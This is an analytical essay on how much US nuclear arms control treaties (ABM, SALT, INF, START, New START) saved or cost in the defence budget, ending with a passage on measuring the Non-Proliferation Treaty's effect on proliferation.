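The closure of Grand Forks is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress shut a site that the treaty had made nearly useless, since 100 interceptors could not stop a large attack and no more sites would be built. Without the treaty, Congress might have kept Grand Forks open as part of a larger system. The Pentagon was still asking for four sites in February 1972, and it had all the ground equipment for Malmstrom under contract. The treaty therefore probably saved the cost of finishing and running Malmstrom, and perhaps one or two more sites.

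The ABM Treaty may have saved more in later decades. By 1980 the Army was studying new systems to protect the planned MX missile, a larger successor to Minuteman. *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, a paper on ballistic missile defence from that period, concluded that the most ambitious design would need far more than 100 launchers, as well as interceptors that released several homing weapons, which the treaty banned. To build it, a president would have had to renegotiate or leave the treaty. But nobody can say how many of these designs would have worked well enough for Congress to buy them.

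### Spending on research

The same paper compares American spending on missile defence development in the late 1960s with the budget for 1980. The figures are in 1980 dollars and leave out the cost of building sites.

| Yearly spending | Late 1960s | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| System technology and development | $800 million | Just over $100 million |
| Supporting technology | $200 million | Just over $100 million |

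Spending on systems fell to about an eighth of its earlier level and spending on supporting technology to about half, a combined drop of almost $800 million a year. The treaty did not require cuts on this scale, since it allowed research on fixed, land-based defences. The Pentagon had said in February 1972 that the country must continue such research if an agreement allowed it.

Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Engineers had finished developing Safeguard by 1975, so a baseline that holds spending at its 1960s level is too high unless the government would have started another large system straight away.

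The Soviet missile-defence development programme was about half the size of the American one in the late 1960s and then grew slowly. By 1980 it may have been five times the size of the American programme. Analysts estimated Soviet spending from what the same work would have cost in the United States, so these ratios are very approximate. The treaty set the same limits for both countries, but only American spending collapsed. The treaty probably mattered because it gave a sceptical Congress another reason to cut a programme with little chance of deployment. Where the government still wanted missile defence, the treaty seems to have saved little on research.

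### SALT I froze launchers and left warheads free

The SALT I interim agreement limited the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers for land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The agreement capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries could therefore replace single-warhead missiles with ones carrying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. For example, putting 50 ten-warhead MX missiles into silos that held three-warhead Minuteman missiles would add 350 warheads without adding a launcher. A government that could not build more silos could still spend money on better missiles for the silos it had.

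This option predated SALT I. According to the National Academies, the United States had begun developing MIRVs in the 1960s, largely to overwhelm the missile defences around Moscow. The ABM Treaty then limited those defences to 100 interceptors, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries went on deploying them.

In *Forgoing SALT*, a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper, Dombey (1986) reports that each side had added about 2,000 strategic warheads since 1982 while broadly keeping to the SALT II launcher limits. By 1986 each had more than 10,000 ready for use.

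SALT I probably saved the United States close to nothing directly. In the June 1972 meeting, Nixon pointed out that his government had no new land-based missile programme to give up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a crash programme to build submarines, and Congress would not have paid for a large expansion anyway.

An indirect saving is more plausible. A limit on Soviet launchers could save American money even if the limit on American launchers did not, because the United States might have felt obliged to respond if the Soviet Union had built hundreds more silos. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine* reports that when Defence Secretary James Schlesinger announced a new targeting policy in January 1974, he said the future size of the American force would depend on what the Soviets did.

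### What SALT II might have saved

During the 1970s the Pentagon drew up contingency budgets in case the SALT II talks failed. These are closer than most evidence to a stated baseline, because they list what the military said it would buy without a treaty. The White House budget office found that, of the strategic weapons on the list, only continued production of the Minuteman III would affect American capabilities in the near term. *Contingency Budgets and SALT II*, a White House memo, suggests as one explanation that existing programmes were all the country needed, with or without an agreement. If so, SALT II would have saved very little.

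The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its main limits. In June 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer respect them. Members of Congress worried about a new arms race, and CBO estimated what one might cost.

Dombey first projected American and Soviet forces under "SALT-type" limits on launchers. American warheads would rise from about 10,500 in 1986 to 13,700 in 1996, when the Soviet Union would have about 15,300. For Soviet forces without limits, she used the top of the CIA's range, 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s. The United States could respond to a buildup of that size in several ways.

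| American response | Cost in 1987 dollars |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | None |
| Keep old submarines and put cruise missiles on more bombers | $1.1 billion up to 1991 |
| Put 867 more MX missiles in existing silos | $27 billion |
| Build 36 more Trident submarines with missiles | $94 billion, plus bases and running costs |

Only the last two responses would fully match the Soviet force. The Trident option would also need three or four new bases at about $2 billion each, and would cost $2.5 billion a year to run. The MX option is much cheaper, but about half of the warheads best able to destroy Soviet silos and bunkers would be in fixed sites that a Soviet attack could destroy.

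The United States might reasonably have done nothing. Dombey calculated that about 9,800 American warheads would survive a Soviet attack that came with some warning, even after the Soviet expansion and if the United States took only the cheap measures. That is slightly more than the 9,300 that would survive under SALT-type limits, because the United States could keep submarines it would have retired under those limits. Whether it needed to match the Soviet total depended on whether its leaders thought surviving weapons were enough to deter an attack or also wanted equal numbers.

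The $27 billion and $94 billion are therefore costs of one response to one possible Soviet decision, and CBO stressed that neither was a forecast. Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that there was a 20% chance that the Soviet Union would expand to 21,000 warheads without limits, and a 50% chance that the United States would then match it. The expected saving from keeping the limits is a tenth of the full cost, or $2.7 billion to $9.4 billion. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, would have put the first probability much lower. He told Congress in June 1986 that dropping SALT would not fundamentally change the size of either side's forces.

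History did not settle the question, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, halfway through the period of the projection.

### The critics of 1979

No SALT agreement could have transformed the defence budget, but strategic weapons still involved large sums. The Trident option would have cost $9.4 billion a year for ten years, which was 38% of what the Pentagon then spent on strategic forces. Opponents of SALT II argued that strategic weapons were the smallest part of the defence budget and that the country could easily afford to compete, but being able to afford the weapons was no reason to give up a chance of not needing them.

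They also argued that SALT I had failed to slow the Soviet build-up. *SALT I Revisited* (1979), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, pointed out that in 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of land-based missile, three of them with MIRVs. One, the SS-19, was over 60% larger in volume than the missile it replaced. American negotiators had believed that the agreement ruled out such an increase, but the Soviet side had refused to accept a numerical definition of a "heavy" missile.

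This is strong evidence that SALT I did not stop Soviet modernisation, but the Soviet Union might have built even more without the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, argued in 1984 that the two SALT agreements had restricted offensive weapons, and warned that exceeding their limits could seriously harm American national security.

The CIA's estimates can support either the view that limits would have reduced the Soviet force or the view that they would not. Its upper figure of 21,000 warheads is 5,700 more than CBO expected with limits. But the CIA also said that the Soviet Union would not necessarily go beyond 12,000 to 13,000 warheads without any limits, which is fewer than CBO expected with them. This does not mean that limits would have increased the Soviet force, because the two agencies may have made different assumptions about Soviet plans.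 Still, a saving based only on the upper figure largely assumes that limits would have reduced the force.

### Weapons bought for the sake of agreement

Treaties can also increase military spending. In June 1972 Laird said publicly that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress refused to fund a new missile submarine and other weapons. Secretary of State Rogers said Laird wanted money for Trident submarines and the B-1 bomber. Nixon thought this condition too threatening, but he also wanted both weapons.

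Only spending that would not have happened otherwise is a cost of the agreement. If Congress would have bought $10 billion worth of submarines anyway, but SALT led it to buy them two years earlier, the cost is about $0.9 billion at a discount rate of 5%. Supporters of an agreement may also fail to keep their promises. Laird said the country needed three programmes under SALT I, but by 1977 only Trident was still going ahead.

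The Carter administration made a similar case for SALT II. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said in April 1979 that the United States would need to expand its strategic programmes even with the treaty, and could continue with cruise missiles, Trident and MX as planned. His statement may have reassured doubtful senators, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that SALT II would save much money.

The ABM Treaty nearly led to another unnecessary purchase, a missile defence site around Washington that the treaty allowed but the United States never built. Nixon told congressional leaders that failing to build it would send the Soviets the wrong signal. In private, Rogers called it a waste of money, and national security adviser Henry Kissinger said that asking for it had been a mistake. Kissinger's staff expected critics to call it a "useless Washington defense that no one wants" (*Special SALT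 Briefing Notes*, 1972).

Safeguard itself may have been the largest such cost. Woolf (2020) recounts in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that when senators tried again in 1970 to stop its deployment, the administration replied that it needed something to trade for limits on Soviet defences, and this argument prevailed. Without the talks, Congress might have ended Safeguard two years before the treaty did, when Grand Forks was much further from completion. In that case the United States would have spent less on missile defence than it did with the treaty.

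Defenders of Safeguard can answer that the Soviet Union would not have accepted limits without it, so the spending secured the treaty. Woolf doubts this, because Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had in Congress and may have wanted limits because of the cost and technical problems of their own defences. Neither view can be tested. Spinardi also doubts that Nixon saw Safeguard only as a bargaining chip, since Nixon pushed hard for the plan to defend the population, the part least popular in Congress. If Nixon would have fought as hard for Safeguard without the talks, less of its cost should be counted as a cost of the treaty.

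The bargaining argument can also keep a weapons program going when nobody intends to trade the weapon away. The Reagan administration used this argument in the 1980s to defend the MX missile, but Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to give the missile up.

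## Budget savings from the INF and START treaties

The SALT agreements mostly let both countries keep the weapons they had, but the INF Treaty and START I required them to give up deployed weapons, so the savings ought to be larger and easier to find. The INF Treaty is the simpler case because it abolished a whole class of missiles, and the United States no longer had to buy, guard or operate any of them.

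### Savings from the INF Treaty

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, published its figures in March 1988, two months before the Senate approved the INF treaty. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) lists 425 Pershing ballistic missiles and 442 ground-launched cruise missiles that the United States would have to destroy, 867 in total.

By then the government had spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II and $3.45 billion on the cruise missiles. Rejecting the treaty would not have recovered this $6 billion, so it counts as a cost of the treaty only if the United States built the missiles in order to trade them away, as the Nixon administration claimed about Safeguard. Otherwise, the treaty's costs and savings depend only on future spending.

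| Expected saving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both missile programmes, fiscal year 1988 | $219 million |
| Both missile programmes, fiscal year 1989 | $240 million |
| Pershing programme alone, up to fiscal year 1995 | $1.2 billion |
| Money recovered from cancelled projects | $50 million |
| Air Force equipment available for reuse | Over $550 million |

Adding up these rows would probably count some money twice. Reusing equipment saves money only if the Air Force would otherwise have bought something similar.

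CBO had given the Senate a much higher estimate, up to $1.1 billion a year. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, recounts that Senator Jesse Helms doubted it and asked GAO for a second opinion. Part of the gap may come from how the two agencies treated staff. GAO later identified 16,701 soldiers and civilians whom the government could reassign or retire because of the treaty. If each cost $30,000 a year (an invented figure), retiring them all would save about $500 million a year. Moving them to other jobs would save nothing in the budget, although the military would gain their work elsewhere.

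Krass puts the cost of destroying the missiles at $128 million. Most of that went on the Pershings, largely because the Army flew them home from West Germany in pieces. He also cites a 1992 analysis that put the cost of monitoring the treaty for its full 13 years at $490 million. Together these costs are about half of what the Army expected to save on the Pershing programme alone by 1995. The treaty therefore very probably saved the United States money, even by GAO's cautious figures.

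All of these savings assume that the missiles would otherwise have stayed in Europe. Krass considers them to have been militarily worthless once Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had transformed relations with the Soviet Union. If so, the United States might have withdrawn them within a few years anyway, in which case the treaty saved only what they would have cost until then. The savings were also modest, since even $1.1 billion a year is only about 2% of what the United States was spending on nuclear forces.

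### Why estimates for START I range from $12 billion a year to almost nothing

START I limited how many warheads and launchers each country could deploy. The countries could mostly still build new weapons, as long as they retired enough old ones to stay within the limits. The treaty's savings would therefore depend on what the United States chose to buy.

CBO's memorandum *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (February 1990) compared three forces that would each comply with the treaty. The savings, in 1990 dollars, are the difference between what the United States spent on similar weapons in 1990 and what it would spend in a typical later year.

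| | Most new weapons | Middle option | Fewest new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX missiles on trains | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small mobile missiles | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Trident submarines | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| B-2 stealth bombers | 132 | 66 | 15 |
| Older Minuteman III missiles kept | 0 | 295 | 500 |
| Warheads ready for use | 8,900 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Saving per year | $3 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion |

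The three forces have almost the same number of warheads, about a quarter fewer than the 11,800 the United States had ready in 1990, but the saving is four times as large in the last column as in the first. The additional $9 billion comes from buying fewer new weapons and running a cheaper force. The treaty permitted these choices but did not require them, and the United States could have cancelled the B-2 without any treaty.

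The cheapest force would have all its land-based missiles in silos that a Soviet attack could destroy. About 2,900 American warheads would survive a surprise attack, 23% fewer than with the most expensive force. A full valuation would have to weigh that loss against the money saved.

In September 1991, two months after the two presidents signed START I, CBO's director gave the Senate a very different estimate. Reischauer (1991) reported that the treaty would save nearly $7 billion a year compared with the government's January 1990 plan, but at most a few hundred million dollars a year compared with the then-current plan. These figures are averages over 15 years, in 1992 dollars.

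| Estimate | Baseline | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | Actual spending in 1990 | $3 billion, $8 billion or $12 billion |
| September 1991 | Plan of January 1990 | Nearly $7 billion |
| September 1991 | Current plan | At most a few hundred million dollars |

These estimates can all be correct because they answer different questions. Under the plan of January 1990, the United States would have bought 132 B-2 bombers and at least 23 Trident submarines, moved its MX missiles onto trains and kept many old Minuteman II missiles. Nuclear forces would have cost about $57 billion a year. By September 1991 the government had reduced the order to 75 bombers and 18 submarines, and the expected cost had fallen to about $50 billion a year.

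The new plan already included most of the reductions that START I required. To comply, the United States would have to remove only about 1,000 more warheads out of 11,500, and eventually about 150 missiles. Reischauer assumed it would do this mainly by taking warheads off existing Minuteman missiles, which saves very little because the missiles still need silos, crews and maintenance. Inspection costs could cancel even that small saving, and probably would in the first few years.

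So the United States would spend just under $50 billion a year with the treaty in both of the 1991 comparisons, and only the starting point differs. The February 1990 estimates use a third starting point and cover fewer kinds of spending, leaving out, for example, the cost of building warheads.

### How much of the $7 billion did START I cause?

Neither of the 1991 baselines is clearly right. If the government cut its plans because it expected a treaty, the current plan already includes some of the treaty's effect, and using it as the baseline understates the saving. If the government would have made the same cuts anyway, using the older plan overstates the saving. Reischauer thought progress in the negotiations may have made the cuts possible, but budget pressure could also explain some of them.

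Suppose that the treaty's direct saving was $300 million a year. If the negotiations caused a quarter of the $7 billion cut, START I saved about $2 billion a year in total. If they caused half, it saved almost $4 billion. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real share.

Later events suggest that the share was fairly low. *Implementing START II* (O'Hanlon, Bryton and Hall 1993), another CBO paper, divided the decline in planned spending since 1990 into three steps, in 1993 dollars.

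| Step | Reduction per year |
|---|---|
| Plan of February 1991, partly in expectation of START I | About $7 billion |
| Plan of January 1992 | About $7 billion |
| START II, signed in January 1993 | About $2 billion |
| Total | About $16 billion |

In the second step, the government cut its purchases of B-2 bombers much further and cancelled the small mobile missile. START I allowed both weapons, and the presidents had not yet agreed on START II. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, which was reason enough to stop buying weapons designed to fight it. Since the government cut $7 billion a year without a treaty requiring it, it might well have made much of the first cut without one too.

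Supporters of the treaty could reply that START I made the second cut safer, because it committed Russia to reductions and gave American inspectors access to Russian bases. That is plausible, but this effect is even harder to measure than the effect of the negotiations on the first cut.

Missile defence raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1991 the US government still planned to deploy a large defence system around 2000. START I did not restrict defences, but the Soviet Union had reserved the right to exceed the treaty's limits if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. According to Reischauer, giving up the system would save over $5 billion a year, and it would be hard to say how much of this was due to START I. It is also hard to call this a saving unless Congress would have paid for the system, and Congress's record on Safeguard suggests that it might not have.

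### Cutting nine-tenths of the warheads would save a third of the money

START I reduced the number of warheads only modestly and its direct saving was small, but much deeper cuts would also have saved less than one might expect. Reischauer estimated U.S. savings under four possible later agreements, compared with the $49.6 billion a year the United States expected to spend.

| Possible agreement | Strategic warheads | Missiles and bombers | Saving per year | Share of spending |
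|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on heavy missiles | 10,500 | 1,600 | $2.3 billion | 5% |
| Limit of 6,000 warheads | 6,000 | 898 | $9.3 billion | 19% |
| Limit of 3,000 warheads | 3,000 | 863 | $14.3 billion | 29% |
| Limit of 1,000 warheads | 1,000 | 722 | $16.7 billion | 34% |

The last option would eliminate more than 90% of the strategic warheads and all of the shorter-range ones, but save only about a third of the money, partly because it would cut the number of missiles and bombers by only about 60%. The planners spread the small force over many launchers with one or a few warheads each, and made more of the launchers mobile, so that the force would be hard to destroy. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but a mobile missile costs more than one in a silo.

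Other costs hardly depend on the size of the force. The country would still have to clean up the sites where it had made nuclear materials, and a president would still need a secure way to command a force of 1,000 warheads.

About a quarter of the $16.7 billion saved under the last option comes from building a smaller missile defence system. If the United States would not have built the larger system anyway, the saving falls to $12.4 billion. But Reischauer used official prices for new weapons, and such weapons had often cost more than that, so cancelling them could save more than he estimated.

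He also assumed that the government would make all its changes to purchases in 1992 and retire old weapons over the next seven years. START I had taken about ten years to negotiate, and a similar delay would have greatly reduced near-term savings. But he noted that tight budgets might lead the government to cut its forces before a new treaty was ready, in which case the treaty would get credit for savings that came from budget pressure.

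### START II and the shrinking value of a warhead limit

START II would have limited each country to 3,500 strategic warheads. O'Hanlon and colleagues credit it with saving $2 billion a year. About $100 million of that comes from no longer operating the MX missile, about $300 million from retiring 33 old bombers, and the remaining $1.5 billion from an assumed reorganisation of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories and factories. The treaty did not limit those facilities, so about three-quarters of the saving credited to it comes from a decision the United States could have made on its own.

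Five years later, CBO estimated a much smaller saving. *Estimated Budgetary Impacts of Alternative Levels of Strategic Forces* (O'Neill 1998) compared the cost of START II with that of keeping the forces START I allowed. It estimated that START II would save about $700 million a year up to 2008 and $800 million a year after that, in 1998 dollars.

Most of these savings would come from retiring four old Trident submarines. If the Navy kept them, it would have to buy about 100 new missiles, modify the submarines to carry them, refuel their reactors and pay to operate them. The two estimates for START II therefore share little more than the savings from operating fewer MX missiles.

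The estimates for a limit of 1,000 warheads changed even more. In 1991 the estimated saving was $16.7 billion a year, or $12.4 billion without missile defences. In 1998 O'Neill put the long-run saving at roughly $2 billion a year.

The two studies counted slightly different things. O'Neill gives the cost of nuclear forces in 1998 as about $20 billion, or $33 billion with environmental clean-up and defences against missiles and bombers. But the main difference is that the United States had stopped buying most of its new strategic weapons by 1998. In 1991, a limit of 1,000 warheads would have cancelled dozens of B-2 bombers and hundreds of mobile missiles. The 1998 budget included only about $2 billion for modernising the force, so there was much less to cancel.

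An arms treaty therefore saves the most money when governments sign it before building the weapons, and saves little when they sign it after losing interest in them, however many weapons it removes.

The savings also depend on how a government complies. O'Neill estimated that a limit of 2,500 warheads could save $1.5 billion a year if the United States retired 200 Minuteman missiles and 10 bombers. If it instead kept all its missiles and removed warheads from them, the limit might save nothing beyond what START II did.

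START II never took effect, so it could save money only if governments changed their plans in anticipation of it. In 1998 the United States planned to retire the four submarines by 2003, even though the presidents had agreed to extend the treaty's deadline to the end of 2007. That suggests the Navy had its own reasons for retiring them.

### What inspections cost

Verification is the main cost to set against these savings. Earlier agreements relied on satellites, but the INF Treaty and START I also let each country send inspectors to the other's bases and factories. CBO's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (September 1990) estimated what this would cost the United States, mainly by interviewing officials and studying the first two years of INF inspections. The table gives its results for START I, with some rows combined.

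| Item | One-time cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying American weapons and silos | $260 million to $1,090 million | None |
| Continuous monitoring of factories | $70 million to $450 million | $80 million to $210 million |
| Visits to bases and other sites | $15 million to $75 million | $9 million to $157 million |
| Research, planning and other costs | $65 million to $215 million | $10 million to $25 million |
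| Total | $410 million to $1,830 million | $100 million to $390 million |

Monitoring a factory is expensive because inspectors live beside it all year and check what comes out. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors did this at Votkinsk in Russia, where a plant made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20. The United States spent about $40 million developing and installing an X-ray machine there to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25 casing.

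Receiving inspectors often costs more than sending them. CBO expected visits to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union to cost the United States $1 million to $2 million a year, while Soviet visits to American sites could cost up to $100 million. The host has to hide secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty, and may have to compensate a factory for lost production. When Soviet inspectors were stationed beside a missile plant in Utah, the American government reportedly spent about $100 million to protect communications in the area.

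CBO counted the cost of cutting the missile tubes out of the Navy's old Poseidon submarines, because the Navy would not have done this without START I. It left out the cost of retiring the submarines, because the Navy was going to retire them anyway. CBO also warned that its totals were economic costs, not additions to the budget. For example, an Air Force crew flying inspectors to Russia may be using hours it would otherwise have spent on training flights.

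Actual costs were lower than forecast, at least for the INF Treaty. Krass compares CBO's forecasts with later GAO figures. CBO had expected monitoring the two factories to cost $30 million to $50 million a year, but GAO put the cost at $12.4 million. Visits to Soviet bases cost about $60,000 each, also less than CBO had forecast. The negotiators then made START I cheaper to verify by reducing the number of continuously monitored factories from the expected four or five in each country to one.

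Krass expected START I to cost the United States $200 million to $1 billion at the start and $50 million to $100 million a year after that. With the initial cost spread over the treaty's 15 years, the total comes to between $63 million and $167 million a year. He compared the cost with savings of $9 billion a year, a figure he attributed to CBO, and concluded that the treaty would save at least 20 times what it cost.

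That ratio depends on crediting START I with cuts that the United States might have made anyway, as Krass partly concedes. A direct saving of $300 million a year would be only about two to five times the treaty's cost. If costs reached the upper end of CBO's 1990 forecast, which works out at about $510 million a year, they would exceed that saving.

These totals also leave out two large items. One is the aid that the United States gave Russia and other former Soviet republics to dismantle their weapons. Krass calculates that about $140 million a year of this aid went towards carrying out START I. Payments at that rate over the life of the treaty would roughly double its cost to the United States, although he expected them to decline.

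The other item is satellites, which officials during the Cold War treated as free for arms control because the United States needed them for military intelligence anyway. Krass estimates that if treaty monitoring accounted for 10% of the budgets of the main satellite and signals agencies, it would cost about $1 billion a year, more than the highest forecast for inspections under START I. But the extra cost may be close to zero if the United States would have launched the same satellites without any treaties.

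Verification can also cost more than it is worth. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and the Reagan administration insisted on measuring large Soviet tests with a cable buried next to the bomb. The cable reduced the margin of error from about 50% to 30%. CBO estimated that verification under this treaty and a related one would cost $50 million to $100 million a year. Krass calls this "verification overkill" because nobody had explained what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating within the wider margin. Both countries soon stopped testing, so the United States never had to pay most of this cost.

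The case for inspections is better for START I, because they also helped each side trust that the other was not preparing to attack, a benefit that no budget study includes. But the treaty looks much less impressive as a way to save money than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests.

### What the end of New START could cost

Another way to value a treaty is to estimate what its end would cost. New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless the U.S. and Russian presidents extended it, and Democrats on the armed services committees had asked CBO to estimate the consequences of expiration. CBO's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimates what the United States would pay to expand from New START's limit of 1,550 warheads to the limits in three earlier treaties.

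The table combines the figures that Breaking Defense (2020) quotes from CBO's announcement with CBO's finding that the Moscow Treaty's limits would cost nothing extra. The figures cover only Defense Department costs, not what the Energy Department would spend on warheads.

| American response | Warheads | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change in plans | 1,550 | None |
| Expand to Moscow Treaty limits | 1,700 to 2,200 | None |
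| Expand to START II limits | 3,000 to 3,500 | $100 million to $172 billion |
| Expand to START I limits | 6,000 | $88 billion to $439 billion |

The ranges are wide because there are two ways to add warheads. The cheaper way is to put more on the missiles and bombers that the United States already has or plans to buy. American missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold, so the United States could reach the START II limits for as little as $100 million.

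The expensive way to reach the START I limits is to keep the same number of warheads on each missile and buy more missiles, submarines and bombers. This would cost $410 billion to $439 billion, plus $24 billion to $28 billion a year to operate the new weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBO*. Production would cost nearly three times as much as under existing plans, Army Technology reports. In return, the United States would have a more flexible force and lose fewer warheads each time an enemy destroyed a missile.

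Supporters of New START used the study to argue for an extension. Inside Defense's *Dems call on Trump to extend New START Treaty* quotes lawmakers who called an extension "clearly the right financial and national security choice" and warned of a costly arms race. The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* also presents the study as support for keeping the treaty.

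The study supports a weaker conclusion because its top figure of $439 billion is the cost of only one possible response, which is to nearly quadruple the number of deployed warheads in the most expensive way. The $94 billion Trident option in CBO's work on SALT II was likewise the cost of one possible response.

To save money, a treaty must also change a country's plans. CBO (2023) projected that the nuclear forces the United States planned under New START would cost $756 billion over ten years, or about $75 billion a year. The ten-year total included $247 billion for modernising missiles, submarines, bombers and the weapons they carry. The treaty limited how many of these the country could deploy, but not how much it spent on replacing them. The most expensive response to the treaty's end would raise yearly operating costs by up to $28 billion, more than a third of the projected yearly cost,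 not counting the cost of the new weapons.

The extension that supporters wanted ran out in February 2026, and the United States and Russia can now choose any of these responses. Part of the baseline can therefore be observed, which is rare for a treaty. If both countries stay near 1,550 warheads for many years, New START was probably saving little money by the end. If the United States expands its arsenal, the treaty may have been preventing some of that spending, but not all of it, because New START never covered China. An American expansion aimed at China might have led the United States to leave the treaty even if Russia had been willing to renew it.

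## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept states from seeking nuclear weapons

The SALT, INF and START agreements limited the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to keep other countries from getting them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament (Sauerteig 2019, *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*). The other members open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under agreements called safeguards.

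If the treaty worked, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than would otherwise have them. How much that lowers the chance of war is a separate question. It is hard to know how many countries would have sought nuclear weapons without the treaty.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

The popular argument for the treaty starts with President Kennedy, who said in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. The United States, Russia, Britain and France already had them in 1963, and China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since. On this argument, the treaty may have kept as many as 16 other nations from acquiring them.

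*The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) gives that argument little support. Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban, five years before governments signed the NPT. He called the spread of weapons a "possibility" and made his forecast conditional on the test ban talks failing, but they produced a partial ban that August. He also said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970. There were five or six when the NPT took effect that year, depending on whether Israel counts, so his forecast was already well off before the treaty was in force.

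Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of American and other forecasts and found them far too pessimistic overall. The table compares five of these forecasts with the countries that have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

| Forecast | Possible new nuclear powers | How many ever built weapons |
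|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build a bomb within five years | 3 |
| Defence Secretary McNamara, 1963 | 8 within ten years | 4 |
| US intelligence estimate, 1966 | India only, over the next several years | 1 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 8 between 1975 and 1985 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and incentives | 2 |

Many early forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed they would want one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. But two years later Beaton and his co-author John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build one since 1957 and was hostile to doing so.

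The 1966 intelligence estimate, written two years before governments signed the NPT, no longer listed any developed country as a likely proliferator. The CIA's 1975 list was about as wrong as the early ones, although the treaty had been in force for five years. Forecasters who knew about the treaty still expected too many nuclear powers, so the gap between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. The treaty may still have worked better than the CIA expected.

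Agreement among the forecasts adds little evidence that they were right, because the forecasters may have shared a bias. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm" that shaped how they saw the nuclear past and future.

### Comparing members with outsiders

A better approach is to compare countries inside the treaty with countries outside it. Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

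The seven are weak evidence that the treaty failed. So few countries have built a bomb that a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. Governments also keep their programmes secret, so researchers are often unsure when one began or ended. Reclassifying a few cases can change a study's findings.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) covers 1970 to 2000 and treats each country in each year as a separate observation. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, using a measure of its prior willingness to join treaties. They then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that looked very similar, including in their estimated likelihood of ratifying. They ran a regression on the matched sample to estimate how membership changed the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons.

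States outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance a year of seeking nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for states inside it, a relative risk reduction of 83%. Over ten years, these chances compound to about 50% outside the treaty (1 − 0.9335¹⁰) and about 11% inside it (1 − 0.9886¹⁰). This conversion assumes that the yearly figure is the chance of starting a programme and that it stays constant. If the figure also counts later years of a programme already under way, the ten-year chances are too high.

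Fuhrmann and Lupu's percentages must describe countries with an unusually high risk of starting a nuclear weapons programme. If 180 states each had a 6.65% chance of starting one in a given year, there would be about 12 new programmes a year. Even at the 1.14% rate for members, there would be two a year, or about 60 over the three decades of the study. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's future, just over 30 states have ever explored the nuclear option. The number of programmes the treaty prevented therefore depends on how many high-risk countries there were.

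| Countries at risk (invented) | Programmes in ten years without the treaty | With the treaty | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 180 | About 90 | About 20 | About 70 |

The first row is much more believable than the last. Many programmes also end without a bomb. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, about a third of those that explored the option. At that rate, preventing four programmes would mean one or two fewer nuclear-armed states. That would still be a considerable achievement, but it is far fewer than the 16 in the popular argument.

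### Why the effect may be impossible to measure

Even the 83% reduction may be partly a selection effect. Suppose the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, and 80 out of 100 countries never want a bomb and all join. The other 20 each have a 6% chance a year of starting a programme, and half of them join. Non-members then start programmes at a rate of 6% a year and members at a rate of 0.7% (10 × 6% ÷ 90), so membership appears to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths.

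CSIS describes three types of member:

- Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons. They joined because membership cost them little and brought access to civil nuclear technology.
- Others wanted weapons but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of punishment then held them back.
- In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it. The later government might want to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans.

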